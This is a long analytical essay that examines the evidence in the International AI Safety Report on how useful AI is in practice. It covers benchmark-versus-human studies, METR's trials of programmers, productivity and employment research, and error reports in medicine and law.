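Chang and colleagues found two reasons. A benchmark gives the model the full question and all the possible answers, whereas people often left something out or phrased the question ambiguously. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch.

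The model's accuracy on a question did not predict well how people would do on it. For people who went straight to the chatbot, the correlation was 0.45, so the model's accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation between questions. If people had passed on the model's answers unchanged, the correlation would have been about 0.9. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.63.

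A more realistic test reduces the difference in accuracy between models alone and people using them. The difference averaged 21 percentage points when the models could reply only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, and ten when they could answer freely.

The stronger model still helped people more, so the benchmark scores ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. The study tested only two models, both from 2024, so it can't show whether benchmark scores would also rank several closely matched models correctly. The Report doesn't give *ChatBench* the asterisk that marks industry-affiliated work, although all three authors list Microsoft Research as an affiliation and the Report's definition of such work seems to cover the paper.

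### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The trial that found a slowdown tested programmers on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

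Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times.

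METR's trial fixed the tasks before randomly assigning them, so programmers could not look faster by splitting up their work. This makes the result easier to interpret. Other trials count lines of code or pull requests, and these counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because programmers split the same work into smaller pieces.

In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

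The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 19%. Becker and colleagues got similar results with other estimation methods, but all of them relied on the same small sample of 16 programmers.

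There is stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. Even if AI added only 2% to their time, they were far off in thinking it had saved them 20%. This is a serious problem for research on programmers' productivity. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own use of such tools, reports that most of this research relies on what programmers report about themselves.

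Screen recordings suggest that the time went to writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results, although programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

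- The programmers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's suggestions were unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The programmers' over-optimism matters because they didn't have to use AI. Those who could tell when it wouldn't help could have worked without it and lost almost nothing.

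The Report states that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on "complex coding tasks", but it omits the confidence interval and the programmers' familiarity with the code. "Complex" describes the projects better than the tasks, since METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Whether the slowdown still holds

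The slowdown probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The results (METR, 2026) came out on 24 February, three weeks after the Report.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
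| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. But METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on something AI could finish in two.

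For example, suppose programmers hold back one task in five, all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI would halve the time for those held back. If AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit, it would save about 13% across all tasks. The real figure could be higher or lower, because nobody measured the tasks they held back.

Other problems make the bias harder to estimate. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR concluded that programmers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only "very weak evidence" of how much faster.

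Evidence about the tools of 2026 is less rigorous. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial had different participants, but the discrepancy is a reason to doubt the respondents' other answers.

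Epoch AI avoided self-reports by examining code that contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex project. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced code estimated to take more than 24 hours to reproduce. That suggests large gains for some people on some days. But the analysis has no comparison group, and it fully counts code that a person working without AI might have sensibly decided not to write.

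The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025. An employer choosing tools in December 2026 should not treat it as a current estimate, though METR's later work doesn't provide a good one either.

### Trials in which AI helped

The International AI Safety Report cites three studies for the 20–30% time saving it reports for programmers using AI. One was run by Google, which sells AI, and found that Google's own engineers were 21% faster on a set task when they used AI. The report marks with a star both this study and one on how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, but not the third, which is about programmers in the public sector.

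An earlier and better-known trial found a much larger effect. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, finished in 56% less time. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task was also unusually favourable to AI because, as Becker and colleagues point out, it was very basic, programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

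According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Cui and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments on Copilot with 4,867 programmers doing ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. Microsoft was again testing a product that it sells. In a related analysis, access to Copilot increased weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

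Junior programmers gained most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) found little or no measurable gain for senior programmers who knew their code well. METR studied this same kind of senior programmer, so the two trials conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

These percentages also measure different things. A 21% cut in time lets someone do about 27% more in the same time, because 1/0.79 is about 1.27. Google's result is therefore about the same size as the 26% rise in completed tasks. A 56% cut in time more than doubles what someone can do in an hour.

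The Report's evidence from other kinds of work comes without caveats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and found large time savings, mostly among the less skilled.

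The consulting study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI both helped and hurt the performance of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants worked faster and better with AI on several tasks that suited it. But those who used it on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The Report cites the study only as confirming a benefit, although it is also a second case, along with METR's trial, of AI making skilled people worse at a realistic task.

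### The two ranges in the labour market section

In §2.3.1, Bengio and colleagues write that productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers in both directions. The ranges come from *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues at University College London, the International Labour Organisation and Oxford. They add that gains are generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange, such as a company's decision to introduce a tool.

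del Rio-Chanona and colleagues interpret the lower gains as a sign that organisations find it hard to introduce AI and fit it into their work. That is plausible, but several other differences could produce the same pattern.

A controlled study usually times a single task, often one that AI does well, while a workplace experiment covers everything in the job. Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI halves that time. A controlled study of coding would report a 50% saving, but the programmer has saved only eight hours, or 20% of the week.

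Workers don't always use a tool their employer provides. If half of them ignore it, the average gain across everyone with access is half the gain among those who use it, unless researchers adjust for this. Gains on simple tasks also tend to be larger in laboratory studies with many beginners than in workplaces with mostly experienced staff.

Some workplace figures may also be too high, because several field studies measured output by lines of code or number of changes. The difference between the ranges therefore does not directly measure how much of AI's benefit is lost between the laboratory and the workplace. Measuring that would require testing the same people on the same tasks in both settings.

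The review's more important limitation is that more than 70% of the experiments used tasks that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify as simple. They rate tasks on the knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other work, and how much context the worker needs, and call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. METR's tasks would probably count as complex, since they required expert knowledge, a lot of context and code that fitted into a large existing system.

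The ranges therefore describe simple tasks better than the work of experienced professionals. On complex tasks, the review found mixed evidence about whether AI helps skilled people more than less skilled ones. It also reports that workers gain more from AI when they know a project well, whereas METR's programmers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Familiarity may help people spot bad suggestions, but it also makes them faster without AI.

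### From saved time to a firm's output

Even if AI makes each worker more productive, the firm may not produce more. For example, a team of programmers might write 20 changes a week, which is as many as their senior colleague can review. If AI lets them write 25, the team still releases only 20, and the review queue grows by five every week. The firm benefits only if it also speeds up the reviews or gives the programmers other useful work.

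*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues (2026) that open-source software projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe software projects in which AI shifted people's time from management to coding. In traditional companies, they often found little change in how the organisation worked, even when individuals became more productive.

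Customers also have to want the extra output. Demirer and colleagues (2026; also described in *The Customer Is the Builder*) found that more new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use did not rise to match. Some of the new applications may have replaced older ones, and others may have attracted hardly any users. Either way, a count of finished applications would overstate the benefit. Bengio and colleagues note that if demand does not grow, a firm may instead use the time saved to produce the same amount with fewer people.

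### What "inconclusive" could mean

By February 2026, trials in several occupations, some with thousands of workers, had found gains from using AI. The verdict of "inconclusive" was therefore already wrong if it means that nobody knows whether AI helps people at work. The Report itself states, in a heading earlier in §1.2, that AI is increasing productivity in medicine, education, software development and other sectors.

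One trial of 16 programmers could not outweigh this evidence, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from it. The Report uses the trial in two different ways. Section 2.3.1 cites it beside the review in a sentence about typical gains and outliers, where a 19% slowdown can only be a low outlier. Section 1.2 cites it as the only negative result in support of "inconclusive".

The word "inconclusive" is easier to defend if it refers to predicting AI's effect on a particular worker and task. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence is inconclusive on *how* AI augments people, and explain that success depends on the task and the user's skill. A single negative trial is useful for such predictions because it shows that a positive average does not guarantee a gain for everyone. The trial also covers experienced people doing demanding work, which most of the other experiments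 do not, so it deserves more weight than a simple count of studies would give it.

Later research supports this narrower reading. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026), Wittig and Mailach reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not allow simple conclusions that hold in every context. When accurate studies measure different things, employers may still lack a common figure to plan with.

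"Usually positive, but variable" would have been a more accurate verdict than "inconclusive". A new employee answering routine customer questions is likely to benefit from AI, while an expert working on familiar code might not have benefited from the tools of early 2025. For experts using today's tools, "inconclusive" fairly describes the size of the effect, partly because so many of them now refuse to work without AI.

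## Adoption, employment and failures recorded in use

Hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use AI themselves, rather than being assigned it by researchers in a trial, and surveys, payrolls and court cases contain evidence of that use. Because this evidence comes from real life, it avoids one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, but little of it measures how well the systems worked.

### How many people use AI

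Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The share of US workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, measured from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product. Elsewhere, use ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries.

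These figures come from different kinds of data and are hard to compare. Microsoft estimated the country figures largely from Windows users, then adjusted for computer ownership and mobile use. The Report also gives rates for US industries, which range from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18% in the information sector, all far below 46%. The industry rates come from a 2024 paper on use by firms, whereas the 46% refers to workers a year later. A worker can use a chatbot at a firm that has not officially adopted AI, so the industry rates and the 46% could both be right.

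The number of people who use AI is weak evidence of how useful it is. A chatbot costs little or nothing to try and runs on devices people already own, which probably explains part of why chatbots spread faster than the personal computer. Someone who asks one idle question a week counts as a weekly user, just like someone who works with AI all day. Users can also misjudge the benefit. Programmers in METR's trial wrongly thought AI had saved them time.

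Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that most Danish employers in the occupations studied encouraged chatbot use, and that this encouragement increased adoption. A rising adoption rate may therefore reflect what managers expect from AI as much as what workers have gained from it.

The Report attributes the growth in commercial deployment to better reliability. That is plausible, but lower prices or fear of falling behind competitors would have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues note that consumers' trust in AI is still low on average and that many companies struggle to adopt it successfully. Repeat purchases would be better evidence than the number of users, since a company that keeps paying for a tool has presumably found a use for it.

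### Why deployment is slow

Companies can take years to build AI into their work, even where many individuals use it. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, while a medical system that matches doctors' accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinical work and training for physicians. The healthcare estimate comes from a 2022 source, so it probably describes specialised diagnostic software better than chatbots, which a doctor can open in a browser.

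Smaller companies, which employ 60% of workers worldwide, often lack the technical staff and computing power to adopt AI, and connecting it to their existing systems can cost more than they can afford. Export controls on advanced chips and conflicting national rules could delay adoption further.

Experts disagree about whether the lag will close quickly. Some expect the rapid uptake of AI tools to continue, because companies will want the gains they see their competitors making. Others argue that organisations and regulators take years to adapt, however good the technology is. The Report's citation for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Report. Bengio and colleagues do not take a side. They point out that policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early and that those designed for slow deployment may not manage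 the risks.

The Report's discussion of the lag in adoption concentrates on regulation, integration, cost and training, but its section on reliability adds that unreliable agents also hamper deployment. It does not estimate how much of the delay each obstacle causes. Without that estimate, it is hard to predict how much better models would speed up adoption. A better model could change companies' minds within months if they hold back mainly because agents make too many mistakes, but it will make little difference if they are waiting for a regulator or would have to redesign people's jobs.

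### Overall employment

If AI were already doing a large share of people's work, employment or pay might have changed. The Report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

For Denmark, the Report cites an article by Humlum and Vestergaard about who adopts ChatGPT, but the labour-market result appears in their other paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Its surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation, including accountants, software developers and customer-support specialists. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to administrative records of earnings and hours.

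They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes changed in groups the technology affected more with how they changed in groups it affected less. For example, if chatbot users' earnings rose by 4% over two years and similar non-users' earnings also rose by 4%, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more to begin with.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The estimates in an early version of the paper ruled out average effects above 1%, according to a news report quoted by FlowingData (2025). A later version gives a limit of 2% after two years. The result also holds for heavy users, workplaces that invested substantially in AI, and early-career jobs.

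A limit of 2% rules out large effects on pay and hours, but not useful time savings. If a chatbot saved a worker 5% of their time and the employer passed on a fifth of the benefit as higher pay, earnings would rise by 1%, which the later version of the study could not distinguish from zero. The worker might also spend the saved time on other tasks and record the same hours.

The 2026 version of the research supports this explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most Danish employers in exposed occupations now have chatbot initiatives and that workers say they are more productive, yet the effects on earnings and hours are still close to zero. Employers have mainly reorganised tasks, according to a summary of the paper from the Chicago Booth business school. New responsibilities include generating content, overseeing AI and integrating it with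 other systems. Workers who adopt chatbots also tend to move into better-paid occupations, but too few have done so to change average earnings. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much the same pattern of quick adoption and slow economic effects.

The US evidence in the Report is harder to weigh. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the Budget Lab at Yale and another by the economist Bharat Chandar without saying how large an effect either study could have missed. Findings from other US research conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. It also describes work by Dominski and Lee that linked greater exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

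Newer payroll data still show no widespread loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They used ratings produced with GPT-4 to rank occupations by how much language models could affect their tasks, then divided the occupations into five groups.

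| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | About +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | About −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | About −11% |

The growth figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample includes only firms that survived the full period. Comparisons between groups within the sample are more informative. Employment in the most exposed occupations still grew, though slightly more slowly than average.

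### Young workers in exposed jobs

The bottom two rows of the table contain the main evidence that AI may already be replacing some workers. If employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 110% of its 2022 level. It was at 89%, which is about 19% lower (89/110 ≈ 0.81). This gap is the study's headline figure, and it is easy to misread as the fall in employment since 2022, which was 11%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

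The Report cites the first version of this study, from August 2025, whose headline figure was a 13% relative decline. That estimate used a statistical adjustment for events at individual firms, so comparing it with the new 19% figure would exaggerate the change. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. To see whether the kind of AI use matters, they used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the task for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Pay changed little in either case.

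The Report cites other studies with similar findings. One, based on US résumés and job advertisements, also found a split between junior and senior staff. In the UK, firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring after the release of ChatGPT, particularly for junior positions. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of that release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. But demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%, so AI also created work for people with the relevant skills.

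Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect, and report three problems with attributing the gap simply to AI. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

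The education result is difficult to interpret because the payroll data are consistent with two explanations. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjustment removes a source of error. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

There is fairly good evidence against another common explanation, that rising interest rates caused the gap by hitting technology companies hard. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It is also unclear why higher rates would hurt young people most in the occupations where AI does tasks for its users. The exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the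 later decline was not just a correction of pandemic hiring. AI therefore seems likely to explain some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

The Danish study found no such effect even in early-career jobs. The difference may come from what each study compares. The Danish study compares employers that use chatbots with employers that don't, so it would show no effect if every employer in an occupation hired fewer juniors because they all expected AI to take over junior work. The US study compares occupations, so it would detect that fall, but it would also pick up anything else that happened to those occupations. The Danish result also covers only two years, while the US gap has continued to grow.

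The finding about young workers is consistent with the one about overall employment. If young people in exposed jobs would normally make up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 0.6%, which growth elsewhere could easily offset.

Neither finding is strong evidence of how reliable AI is. An employer that stops hiring junior staff may have found that AI does their work well, or may only expect it to. Another may keep all its staff because they now spend their time correcting the AI's mistakes.

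### Medicine: exams and real patients

Medical evidence bears more directly on reliability. The International AI Safety Report notes that leading models can pass medical exams, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a 2023 study of ChatGPT on the US licensing exam. In some simulated settings, AI systems have also diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians. But the Report warns that real-world use reveals limitations that benchmarks miss.

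An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms matter. *ChatBench* showed that people using chatbots often leave out relevant details even on simple test questions. A doctor can ask about a missing symptom, but a chatbot that answers immediately may give advice for the wrong illness.

The figures in the Report support the warning less well than they first appear to. For example, the Report cites *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* by Singhal and colleagues (2023) for the finding that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. This figure follows the sentence about real-world use, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as a share of the questions that researchers posed, so it is a test result and not a rate of harm among patients. The models tested are also at least three years old.

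The Report does not give the number of questions behind the 19% figure, so its precision is unclear. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way with 100 questions, but only about two with 1,000. The Report also doesn't say how often physicians' written answers to the same questions were potentially harmful. The models would look dangerous if the physicians' figure were 5%, but the difference would be small if it were 15%. "Potentially harmful" could cover anything from a missing warning to a lethal dose.

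The other figure comes from the study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, a preprint by Bhimani and colleagues (2025). The Report gives the total but not the number of unsafe or ambiguous responses. Thirty such responses would be a rate of about 0.01%, and 30,000 would be about 10%. An ambiguous answer is also much less serious than an unsafe one, so a rate that combines them would be hard to use even if it were known. The Report also doesn't specify whether the people in these interactions were patients seeking care or testers playing that role.

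These studies show that a model can pass an exam and still give bad medical advice, but not how often this happens or whether patients would be better off without the model. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of real conversations, have clinicians grade them without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had answered, and track what happened to the patients.

AI can also cause harm in medicine by making doctors worse at their jobs. The Report describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed, and because it looked at colonoscopies, the result may not apply to chatbots. Tests of the AI alone could not have found this problem, because it appears only when doctors work without the AI.

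### Errors in court and customer service

The Report's examples from outside medicine are individual cases. Lawyers have submitted briefs citing precedents that an AI invented, and a customer-service system told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that did not exist. The citation numbers for these examples seem to be mixed up. The one for the fares leads to a paper about ChatGPT as a lawyer, while an article about Air Canada's chatbot, presumably the intended source, is cited beside an entry on arithmetic failures.

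Such cases show that AI errors have reached courts and customers, and that a small error can become expensive because the lawyer or airline is responsible for what the system wrote. But a list of incidents can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures it leaves out and nobody has counted the times the system worked.

Suppose each of the 700 million weekly users asks one important question a week, and one answer in a million causes serious harm. There would be about 36,000 serious cases a year, and a public list of 364 would contain 1% of them. If only one answer in 100 million caused serious harm, there would be about 364 cases a year, and the same list would be complete. Readers could not tell from the list alone which rate is right, even though one is 100 times the other.

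Some kinds of error are also much more likely to be discovered. An opposing lawyer can look up a precedent and find that it does not exist, and a court decision makes the mistake public. Someone who follows bad medical advice at home may recover anyway, or may never connect the advice with what happened. Lists of incidents therefore probably overstate how common legal errors are relative to medical ones.

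Many users do not notice mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer, so users who trust AI more may report fewer of its errors.

A list of incidents can grow even as systems become more reliable. If use triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by 50%. The Report describes this combination of more reliable systems and much wider deployment. Several governments have introduced rules for reporting incidents, which should make the lists more complete, but calculating a failure rate would still require companies to disclose how often people use their systems and for what.

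### Success rates and time savings in research

OpenAI's internal data include the total number of attempts. In October, its agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks. That rate accounts for failures, so it is better evidence of reliability than a list of incidents or a count of users.

Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. The average success rate could therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stayed the same. If monitoring made up a quarter of the work and serving code the rest, the average would be about 39%. If monitoring made up three quarters, it would be about 66%.

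Staff also choose which tasks to give agents. They may pick more suitable tasks as they learn what agents do well, which would raise the success rate, or harder tasks as agents improve, which would lower it. The doubling from 23% in March is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure improvement on a fixed set of tasks, as a benchmark would.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. This shows how heavily the company relies on its agents, but OpenAI does not have to pay list prices for its own models. An outside laboratory paying those prices would need to gain much more from each task to justify the same use.

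Surveys cover more researchers but depend on the researchers' own estimates. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 17% of a 40-hour week. Two of the three organisations belong to a company that sells AI, and people's estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong. The seven-hour figure is better read as a sign that scientists find AI helpful than as a measurement of time saved.

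About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers may be more reliable than estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, because researchers can more easily see untested ideas accumulate. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

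A longer backlog of ideas may help a laboratory. If it can test ten ideas a month, it may learn more by choosing them from 50 than from 15. But it benefits only if someone can tell which ideas are promising, and METR's November results suggest that AI is still much weaker at this judgement than at work a program can check.

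## How the Report weighs the kinds of evidence against each other

The International AI Safety Report draws on all these kinds of evidence, from exam scores to payroll records, and their results often conflict. It does not explicitly rank them or provide a scale for grading studies. It comes closest in the introduction, where Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This distinction shows which risks researchers have documented best, but not how to weigh a benchmark result against a field experiment that contradicts it.

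### The ranking in practice

Readers can still infer a ranking from the evidence behind each of the Report's main claims.

| Claim | Evidence that decides it | Evidence that counts for less |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving fast | Benchmark scores over time, the Mathematical Olympiad, METR's time horizons | Doubts about what the scores measure |
| Agents are unreliable | Failures on long tasks in tests, the 80% time horizon | Rapid commercial adoption |
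| AI's practical value is uncertain | METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down | A larger number of trials that found gains |
| Overall employment has barely changed | National studies from Denmark and the United States | Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect |
| Developers cannot rule out that AI could help novices make biological weapons | Developers' tests before release, expert-level scores on laboratory problems | Practical obstacles to making a weapon, earlier trials that found little effect |

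For jobs, the Report gives the most weight to outcomes in the real economy. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are exposed to AI, but they rely on the national studies for what has happened to employment so far. They also write that even benchmarks made of real work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages, though they can indicate which occupations AI is likely to affect. It makes sense to give payroll data more weight than exposure estimates, which measure only what could happen.

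The Report gives benchmarks the most weight when judging the speed of progress. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a biased test can still show a trend correctly. If a test makes every model look 20 percentage points better than it is, a rise from 50% to 80% is still a real gain of 30 points. The trend is misleading only if the bias changes. Suppose models memorise more of the answers each year, so that the test overstates ability by 10 points at first and by 25 points later. A rise in scores from 50% to 85% would then mean a real gain of only 20 points, from 40% to 60%. Something like this probably happened to SWE-bench Verified. The claim of fast progress is more secure because it also rests on unpublished problems and newly written Olympiad questions.

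The evidence that agents are unreliable also comes largely from tests, so the Report in effect gives more weight to a test that a system fails than to one it passes. This is reasonable because test tasks are usually tidier than real work. An agent that fails with complete instructions will probably also fail without them, but one that succeeds may still struggle with messier work. The argument doesn't apply when the test is harder than the job, for example because the agent can't ask the client questions or a hidden check requires a function name that the instructions don't mention.

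The Report ranks evidence least consistently when the studies are small. Several early trials found that AI gave people little or no help with tasks related to making biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues discount these trials because the samples were small, the participants may have been unrepresentative, and AI has improved since. METR's trial of programmers had similar weaknesses, but §1.2 of the Report cites its finding of a 19% slowdown without mentioning them. Both choices made AI look worse, because they discounted evidence suggesting that it was not very dangerous and accepted evidence suggesting that it was not very useful.

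### Which explanations could turn out to be wrong

The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why AI systems can score well on benchmarks and still be of limited use in practice. Each reason explains this only if some observation could count against it.

Saying that capabilities are uneven does not pass this test by itself, because it only restates that systems succeed at some things and fail at others. It would be an explanation if it predicted where the failures occur. The Report's technical supplement gives a basis for such a prediction. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose many solutions, a program can check them, and developers can train the next model on the correct ones. In creative writing or strategic planning, answers are harder to check, so errors can build up from one round of training to the next. Bengio and colleagues also wrote in their October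 2025 article about the First Key Update that progress was most striking where answers are easy to verify.

This predicts that AI will improve fastest at work a program can check. METR's November results fit the prediction, since models did worse at work that requires judgement. Other results fit less well. In 2025, leading models did badly at counting the stripes on altered logos, although anyone can check the answer. Scores also rose quickly on GDPval, even though human experts judge the work. Ease of checking therefore explains at most part of the unevenness.

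The claim that benchmarks overstate usefulness is easier to test because the overstatement has several possible causes with different consequences. If leaked answers were the main cause, models would do badly on problems that nobody had solved. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that leaks cannot explain all of the models' success in mathematics. If tidy instructions were a cause, scores would fall when testers removed some of the context, as they did when OpenAI shortened the instructions in GDPval. Bengio and colleagues suggest in their article that another cause is developers sometimes tuning models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over well to real use. A tester could check for this by comparing scores on a famous benchmark with scores on a similar private one.

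The executive summary makes the broader claim that test results do not "reliably" predict usefulness or risk. This is harder to refute because the Report doesn't specify how good a prediction has to be. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether the correlation of 0.45 in *ChatBench* is high enough. A testable version would set a threshold, such as requiring scores to explain at least half of the variation in how well models do at work, which would take a correlation of about 0.71.

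Slow deployment can explain small effects on employment even if AI systems are very capable, because a company has to reorganise its work before AI can affect its output or staffing. It does not explain why agents fail freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, since those failures do not depend on how quickly companies adopt AI.

In their article, Bengio and colleagues add that researchers need time to collect and analyse data on productivity and revenue. This is true, but an explanation that relies on two delays is hard to refute. If Danish earnings show no effect after two years, a supporter can reply that companies have not adapted yet or that the data do not yet capture the effect. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing similar companies that began using the same tools at different times. If those with three years' experience gained no more than those with six months',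 delay would be a poor explanation.

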